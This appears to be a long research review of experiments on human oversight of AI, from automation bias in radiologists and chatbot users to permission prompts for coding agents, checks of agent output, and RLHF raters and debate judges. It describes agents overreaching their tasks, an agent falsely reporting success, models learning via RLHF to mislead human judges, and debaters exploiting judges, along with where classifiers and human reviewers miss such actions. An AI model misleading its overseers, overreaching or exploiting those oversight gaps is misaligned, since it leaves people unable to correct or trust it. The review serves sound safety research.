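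Participants given cognitive forcing still followed some wrong suggestions, but less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction will tend to choose a less safe one. Cognitive forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, and apparently did least for the people who most needed a push to think.

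Deciding before seeing an AI's advice may simply make people more stubborn, although in theory it should prevent anchoring, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as the tendency to agree with an AI's decision more readily when it comes before one's own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. In signal detection terms, this looks like a shift in the criterion rather than better sensitivity. Such a shift improves decisions if people were too ready to agree with the AI, but otherwise makes them worse.

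Cognitive forcing takes time, which limits where it makes sense. A 30-second delay on each of the programmer's sixty daily prompts would take half an hour a day and would probably lead her to switch the prompts off. Using the delay only before irreversible deletions might take a minute a day. The nutrition experiment lasted a single session, so it doesn't show whether people would still think during the delay after a month or look at their phones instead.

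### Radiologists, recruiters and lenders

Crowdworkers have little expertise and little at stake, so results from professionals matter more for oversight. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. After ten correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more mammograms, 12 of which had wrong suggestions.

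| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group wrongly rated more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. The figures compare different mammograms rather than the same ones with and without a suggestion, so harder images may explain part of the drop. Wrong suggestions were also much more common than a hospital would tolerate, though that would normally make people more suspicious of them.

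Wrong advice may mislead people whether they think it comes from an AI or a human expert. In an earlier experiment led by Susanne Gaube, 265 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Human experts had written all of it. The radiologists among the participants rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label, but wrong advice reduced accuracy under both labels. Like the pilots who said they would never shut down an engine because of one message, the radiologists expressed more scepticism than their decisions showed.

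Other medical experiments found the opposite problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists a real AI system's predictions for chest X-rays. On average, the predictions did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's information relative to their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists stopped making these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

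A trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) with 50 physicians had a similar result for a chatbot. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone, prompted by the researchers, scored about 90%.

These results are compatible with the mammogram study. A radiologist can follow an AI system too often when it is wrong and not often enough when it is right, because she cannot tell when it is right. Telling her to be more sceptical would only shift her criterion for accepting its advice. She needs better evidence about each case, or a way of dividing cases between her and the system that doesn't depend on her telling good advice from bad.

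In hiring and lending, a person overseeing an AI system may be looking for discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied such oversight with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

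The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. Their decisions were less biased by gender when the AI was fair, although their own biases still played a part. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. From their answers, they also seemed to need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

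These professionals probably lacked epistemic access, since discrimination is hard to detect one case at a time, and the interviews suggest that their intentions did not fit the role either. Showing them acceptance rates by gender might solve the first problem but would do little about the second, which depends on what the employer rewards. Changing the AI had a clearer effect on discrimination than the presence of an experienced professional did, so a company that relies on reviewers to correct a biased system would probably do better to fix the system itself.

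### Cognitive surrender

People who use a chatbot choose when to ask for advice, but few of these experiments gave participants that choice. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, studied people who had this choice in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own reasoning. They contrast this with offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but continues to think about it.

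Their three experiments used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. Participants answered seven such questions and could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a confident explanation each time.

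In the first experiment, 238 people had access to a chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they opened it, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80%. People without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. People with access got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was faulty. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

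The second experiment limited some participants to 30 seconds per question. This lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot, but people who opened it followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72% and 75%). In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the control group.

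This partial improvement looks less encouraging when compared with people's unaided performance. Each participant answered one question without the chatbot. The control group got 42% of these right, and 31% of the questions on which the chatbot was faulty. The group with rewards and feedback got 64% right unaided and 46% with the faulty chatbot, so faulty advice lowered their accuracy by 18 or 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 in the control group. Across accurate and faulty answers, they did no better with the chatbot (63%) than without it. Rewards and feedback made people think harder about everything, but did not clearly protect them from bad advice. Shaw and Nave always combined the two, so their experiment can't show which one had the effect.

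"Surrender" may be the wrong word. People who consulted the faulty chatbot gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. But the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that many people reach by themselves. Someone who thought about the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at ten cents and then got the same answer from the chatbot would count as having surrendered. The measure doesn't show how much people thought, and it doesn't separate cognitive surrender from automation bias, although Shaw and Nave present surrender as a broader form of dependence.

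Following the chatbot was also more reasonable than the name suggests. Participants had good reason to expect a well-known chatbot to solve short puzzles, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. In the first experiment, access raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's reliability, they would gain from access as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Even participants who received feedback had the chatbot for only six questions, and it was wrong on about three of them, so they had little chance to learn that it was unreliable.

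The experiments provide good evidence that people adopt fluent wrong answers and feel more confident afterwards, because Shaw and Nave assigned the chatbot's errors at random and found this three times. As they acknowledge, the evidence comes from one type of puzzle and a single session. For a user who wants a quick answer, the habit may be worth the errors it causes. An overseer with the same habit adds little, since her decisions are only as good as the system she is supposed to check.

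*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a later experiment in which people with AI advice were less willing to give that answer, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The experimenters chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so it remains unknown whether advice that is usually right has as strong an effect. "I don't know" is often the safest response for an overseer, because it leads a radiologist to ask a colleague or a programmer to look for a backup, but a permission prompt that offers only "allow" and "deny" doesn't include that option.

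## Experiments on supervising AI agents

An AI agent takes a series of actions itself, whereas a tool that gives advice leaves each action to the person. The agent's overseer has to judge actions that she did not choose and that often come faster than she can read them, and she may find a mistake only after the agent has built on it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that neither testing an agent before release nor reviewing its finished work can replace supervision while it runs. Developers make agents to handle tasks that nobody specified in advance, so they cannot list every sequence of actions to test, and reviewers who see only the output miss some kinds of error.

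People can't approve every action either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this for long chains of actions and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen partly by how risky and reversible an action is. It also proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This saves effort, but people also check reliable agents less, so the remaining approvals may be less effective.

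Researchers have begun to measure how well people supervise AI agents. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and so does much of the work on agents.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an unusually large study of permission prompts in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

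Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automated classifier, a second AI model that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
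| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Each tester encountered a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real work than the frequent failures in many laboratory studies. The large number of testers also makes the estimate precise, and the true rate for similar people in the same conditions is probably between 12% and 16%.

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. So large a shortfall is unlikely to be chance, so some commands were probably hard for both. A person who clicks through prompts in this way is a poor second check, even when the classifier misses enough commands to need one.

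The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many permission prompts. But if the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, part of the drop comes from differences between testers. Fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Reducing the number of prompts is therefore unlikely, on its own, to raise detection much above 17%.

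Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, and how to interpret the 13.6% depends on that number. If they refused 1% of harmless commands, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.2. They could then distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent but wanted strong evidence before refusing, and a reminder of the harm a missed dangerous command can do might have helped. If they refused 10%, their d′ was about 0.2, hardly better than guessing, and a reminder would mostly have led them to refuse more harmless commands.

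### From the result to the default

Anthropic used this result, among others, to justify making automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. This reasoning holds only if real users are about as inattentive as the testers and the classifier performs about as well on real mistakes as on the planted ones.

Real users would probably stop somewhat more dangerous commands than the testers did. The testers had nothing to lose and were not working on their own code, whereas a programmer may recognise the name of a customer's folder. Being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual, but they still didn't know the project as its owner would. Real stakes don't always prevent such mistakes, though, as the radiologists' missed cancers show. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts in practice, but that rate is consistent with either careful or careless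 review. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that ordinary users read permission prompts closely, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they would stop in their own projects.

The classifier's 89% should also be read with caution, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the company's agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Users know best what they meant to permit, and some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them. Anthropic wrote that for someone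 who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression".

Anthropic has since revised the classifier with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites an outside test in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

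Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real work, but an AI model did the grading and users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for riskier projects, manual approval would look worse than it is.

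The company sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It also reports that business customers who use automated review complete about 25% more code changes. Its counts may still be accurate, but outsiders would need the list of planted commands and the false alarm rates to judge how fair the comparison was.

The evidence seems strong enough for users who approve prompts out of habit. Even a classifier that missed three dangerous actions in ten would protect them far better than they protect themselves. The evidence does not support the same conclusion for users who read every prompt, and Anthropic still recommends in its post that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is sensible, but reviewers need something better than the ordinary prompt, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even when they were fresh. In October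 2026, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps, although its data came only from Claude Code. Many users of those apps are not programmers, and Yan's experiment is closer to their situation.

### When the agent does more than it was asked

Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required eleven of the actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included reading the user's bank transactions, permanently deleting an old timesheet and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to allow each action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI reviewer referred to them. The third group began by setting rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

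| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| The person, for actions an AI reviewer refers | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules, with "ask" as an option | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The first group blocked overreach more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. Their task was easier because nearly two in five of the actions were overreach, the prompts described each action in everyday language, and the participants had no other work to do. Having people approve actions one by one therefore does not always lead to low detection, though few people would use an agent that overreached this often.

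Yan's AI reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Anthropic's classifier instead blocks an action and has the agent look for another way. Both count as automated review, but Yan's reviewer prevents an overreaching action only if the person rejects it.

The 35 participants who set rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. When later asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that overreached. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked both attempts to read it without stopping any required action, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

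Yan's definition of overreach may be stricter than what the participants wanted. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and may have wanted it. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setters later, outside the random assignment, and only the difference between them and the first group held up after statistical correction. The result is a reason to be cautious about "ask" as a middle option, but it doesn't settle whether rules work.

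### Defects that pass the checks

Unlike a dangerous command, which is visible in the prompt, a mistake in an agent's finished work can be one that nothing on the screen reveals. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The users said they checked less when the stakes seemed low or when the AI had been doing well. Several had realised this only when something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

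In the laboratory experiment that followed, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and in the remaining two it visibly failed the checks, with a comment that pointed to the problem. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

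Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that asks reviewers how sure they are would therefore learn little about which approvals to worry about. Ratings of thoroughness were slightly more useful, because participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other tended to say they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

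In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they misread it. Telling participants which requirement was still untested would probably have helped more than telling them to check more.

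The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with programming experience, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. If these results hold in larger samples, employers can't expect people to become good overseers merely by using agents a lot, and deskilling would remove the programming knowledge that helped here.

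The participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who fixed the defect moved their eyes less often and less far. But among the 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed the other, these differences disappeared, and one related measure reversed. Heart and breathing measurements didn't differ between success and failure. Successful participants spent more of their time not typing and took 10.8 minutes per task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed the defect, but they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair.

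After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They checked about as often as before, but their tests were more often relevant and they recognised more of what the tests showed. Because everyone received the feedback, practice may explain some of the gain. Visible failures had a briefer effect, if any. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

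The 39% is an average over six planted defects, whose success rates ranged from 8% to 75%. A different set of defects could easily have given a different average. The participants also knew that the project didn't exist and that they would hand off code they hadn't written, and one said in the interview afterwards that the tasks felt too unimportant to check thoroughly.

### Showing people what the agent did

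An interface might help by making the relevant evidence easier to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates web pages and logs its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In the most common error, the agent could not find the price for a young visitor and estimated it. This happened six times. Participants noticed it three times but did not manage to get the right answer. The information was in the log, but participants found the log long and repetitive.

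The second study compared three summaries of the log. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flow chart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, so a summary that displays the plan clearly may lead people to trust a wrong answer.

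For the third study, the researchers joined the checklist to the full log and compared this design with the ordinary log. Each participant judged four answers with each design, half of them wrong:

| | Ordinary log | Checklist and linked log |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

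Twelve people are too few to tell whether accuracy really improved. The size of the rise in misplaced confidence is also uncertain, but the rise has a plausible cause. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's log, so when the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. The checklists gave participants quicker access to the agent's own account of its work. The programmer would be in the same position if her prompt displayed a tick beside "files are temporary" because the agent had concluded that they were. A tick based on a separate record, such as the list of backups, would be better evidence.

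### Approving plans and flagging choices

A person can approve the agent's plan before it starts instead of reviewing a log afterwards. People seem to engage more with plans than with permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, though some of the plan rejections may only express a change of mind about what to build. Approving a plan cannot catch guesses the agent makes later. In the aquarium study, the agent estimated the missing price while it was working, so nobody could have found that guess in the plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

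Checkpoints in the middle of a task could catch what a plan leaves out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming once at the end. This preference makes it more likely that people would leave such checkpoints on, but it is weak evidence that the checkpoints would catch more errors, since people disliked the most effective cognitive forcing designs.

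Checkpoints work best at the choices that matter, which a person or a program must first identify. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can identify them. Unlike the experiments above, it measured only software. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts of 100 examples each. In the first, the researchers deleted requirements from a task description, and the model must identify which of the code's behaviours the description no longer specifies. In the second, they changed the code's behaviour in ways the existing tests do not detect, much like the silent defects in the Python experiment. The third uses real conversations with coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The model must find that decision and the evidence for it.

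Sun and colleagues gave eight models either the original material or a version that grouped related pieces of evidence and linked them to their sources. Grouping helped in most comparisons. On the real conversations, the two best models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence for 61% of objectionable decisions with grouping and 55% without. These rates may be lower in real work, because the benchmark includes only decisions that users noticed and complained about.

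The researchers also connected their method to a working coding agent in five demonstration cases. In one, the agent had reported a successful connection to an online service when it had only reused a stored response, and the added review revealed this. Five chosen cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does or how overseers would use the flags. An overseer who sees three flagged choices may examine those well and assume that everything else is fine, which would be an error of omission if the model had missed a fourth.

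## Experiments on people who rate AI output for training

A mistake that many raters share can affect every later user of the model, while a reviewer who misses a defect in an agent's code lets through only that defect.

### How ratings become a training signal

The best-known way to train a model on people's ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect raters' choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. Developers use the reward model because having people judge every answer during training would be too slow and expensive.

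In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines how likely raters are to prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn to score the wrong answer about 0.4 higher. A model trained only to maximise that score will give the confident wrong answer every time, not 60% of the time. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

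Careless but impartial raters do less damage. Their mistakes narrow the gap between the two scores, but the right answer still scores higher, and collecting more ratings makes that result more certain. More ratings would not correct the preference for confidence, only measure it more precisely.

### The case for experiments on people

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that making AI safe is partly a problem of understanding the psychology of raters. If a system learns what people want from their answers to questions, it can only be as good as those answers, and people have biases and limited knowledge. Only experiments can show how a particular way of asking interacts with those weaknesses. Irving and Askell thought most AI safety researchers lacked the background to run them. The experiments could start before AI improved, since volunteers could play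 the part of the AI system.

Irving and Askell's main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which one won. The judge may be able to follow an argument that she could not have thought of, and each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. Debate could remove a bias that she gives up once somebody points it out, but if she likes hearing her biases confirmed, the debaters will learn to confirm them. They guessed that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and did not know whether people are above it.

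They wanted experimenters to find out whether honesty is the winning strategy. Honest debaters usually winning would not be enough to show this, because amateurs may lie badly while training produces debaters who lie well. In one of their own informal trials, a layperson judging a debate misunderstood the question, which came from theoretical computer science, and chose the lying debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Letting the judge ask questions solved this problem in the next trial.

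Irving and Askell wrote on OpenAI's website that the company was starting this research and hiring social scientists. Julian Michael and colleagues ran debates between people in 2023, much as Irving and Askell's paper had proposed, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues still found little experimental work on how evaluators' biases affect such methods in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Three experiments published in October 2026, with almost 1,300 participants in total, measured how well ordinary people recruited online judge, alone or in groups. They do not show whether selecting or training people would produce better judges, which Irving and Askell also wanted to know.

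### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model can learn from training to exploit raters' weaknesses without anyone intending it. For two tasks, they had people judge answers the model gave before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

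For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the reward model either on ratings of similar answers or on a general collection of people's preferences between chatbots. They had too few ratings of programs to train one for the programming task. They had noticed that the students relied on a few simple tests, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
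|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the AI was trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, although hardly any more were correct. With the first kind of reward, their judgments were less accurate than coin tosses. People used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become lazier. With the first kind of reward, their errors rose by almost 16 points while approvals rose by only 6, so they probably also rejected more correct answers rather than simply becoming more lenient.

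The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that the students could not follow, so they relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test they wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's version passed 58.3%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models improved and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, caused the problem.

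The programming result comes from training models against a crude imitation of human checking, not actual ratings. The models were also small ones from 2023, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that the underlying problem remains. A weaker AI model judges debates during training, and the researchers expect debaters to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Because the judge was not a person, the work cannot update the error rates in the table.

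### Critiques and other help for raters

If raters miss errors because checking is hard, another AI model could point them out. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, and the critiques also helped with summaries that other people had written to mislead. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, built a critic for computer code that caught more bugs than paid reviewers did but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

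These results measure how many flaws people find, which is not quite the same as accuracy. A rater who believes a false criticism may mark down the better answer, and one who relies on the critic may overlook flaws that the critic misses.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what happens when AI assistance is wrong. Their 416 raters answered questions such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Some raters worked without AI help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model, with a reason for each, or worked through subtasks for which the AI had often filled in the answers. A vote among three raters decided each question.

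Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on items that the assisting model got wrong by itself, accuracy fell from more than 36% to less than 22% with either kind of help. Raters working alone recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for those with help. Seeing alternatives did little to prevent these errors. On one test of deception, when the AI's top candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a candidate chose the right one, even though the candidates appeared in random order.

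Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused all of the difference. The effects also varied by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias, but candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions. Raters also corrected the model less often with candidate answers, on about 7% of all items compared with 12.7% without help. This is bad for training even where average accuracy rises, because human ratings add most where they correct the model.

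Recchia and colleagues tested whether it helps to show raters arguments for both possible answers to a question. Their 192 participants answered difficult two-choice questions in law, medicine and an invented language, then questioned an AI model that they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, although they did better on questions the model got wrong, according to an exploratory comparison. These participants also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so they may have been less willing to accept its answers rather than better at spotting its errors.

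### Debate with human judges

Debate has helped people most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In the 2023 debates between people, debaters could quote from a story the judge had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. This setup is a fair model of a rater who lacks time to read the evidence, but a less good model of one who has all the evidence and can't tell whether the reasoning is sound.

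In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no privileged access to the answers. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

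Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human judgement, but the size of the gain partly reflects the debate group's low starting point. There were two possible answers, so people who set aside their old beliefs and guessed would have reached 50%. Each of these groups had fewer than 100 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger when the debate group is combined with the people who judged a debate before discussing it in a group. Of all these people, 61% were right, which is better than guessing, but about two in five were still wrong.

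Combining several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. Confident judges were more often right, so a developer could use only their ratings, but reaching 75% accuracy this way would mean discarding nearly three-quarters of the judgements. When weaker AI models replaced the people as judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

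In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether style alone can win a debate. They had 369 people read debates in which AI systems argued over which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. In most debates, one side, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, used a rhetorical trick such as padding, professional-sounding jargon or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Speaking order seemed to matter more. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

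Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so average rhetoric would probably have less effect. However, training also favors tricks that work. The experiment did not test whether debaters would discover such tricks on their own. The results do suggest that raters need help focusing on physical evidence, because those who cited it to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those who cited it may simply have been better judges, so researchers would still have to test whether directing raters to such evidence improves their verdicts.

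Another option is to restrict how much the debaters can write. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, limits of up to 150 words stopped debaters from exploiting the AI judge, but a short limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle error. Even better arguments may not settle every question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that methods such as debate assume a person can correctly judge each small question that remains at the end. Experts may disagree on some of those questions, such as how much an experiment reveals about a model's intentions.

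### When approvals become training data

The raters in these experiments knew that judging was their job, whereas the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear involves people who produce training data as a by-product of other work. A tired overseer approves more of what an agent does. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training favours whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Later overseers then have less reason to look closely and approve still more. The programmer's click on the sixtieth prompt would train the next version of the agent to treat deleting the customer's folder as correct, even if no developer intended this.

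Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not test it. Its links have very different support:

| Link | Evidence so far | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tired people approve more | Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions | How much of the drop was fatigue |
| Developers treat approval as success | Mitchell and colleagues cite evaluations of agents that use completion and disapproval rates | How far companies train agents on everyday approvals |
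| Training makes bad work easier to approve | Wen and colleagues found this for answers and programs | Whether it happens with current agents and permission prompts |
| Easier approval weakens later oversight | Indirect, from experiments on complacency | Whether the cycle gets worse with each round |

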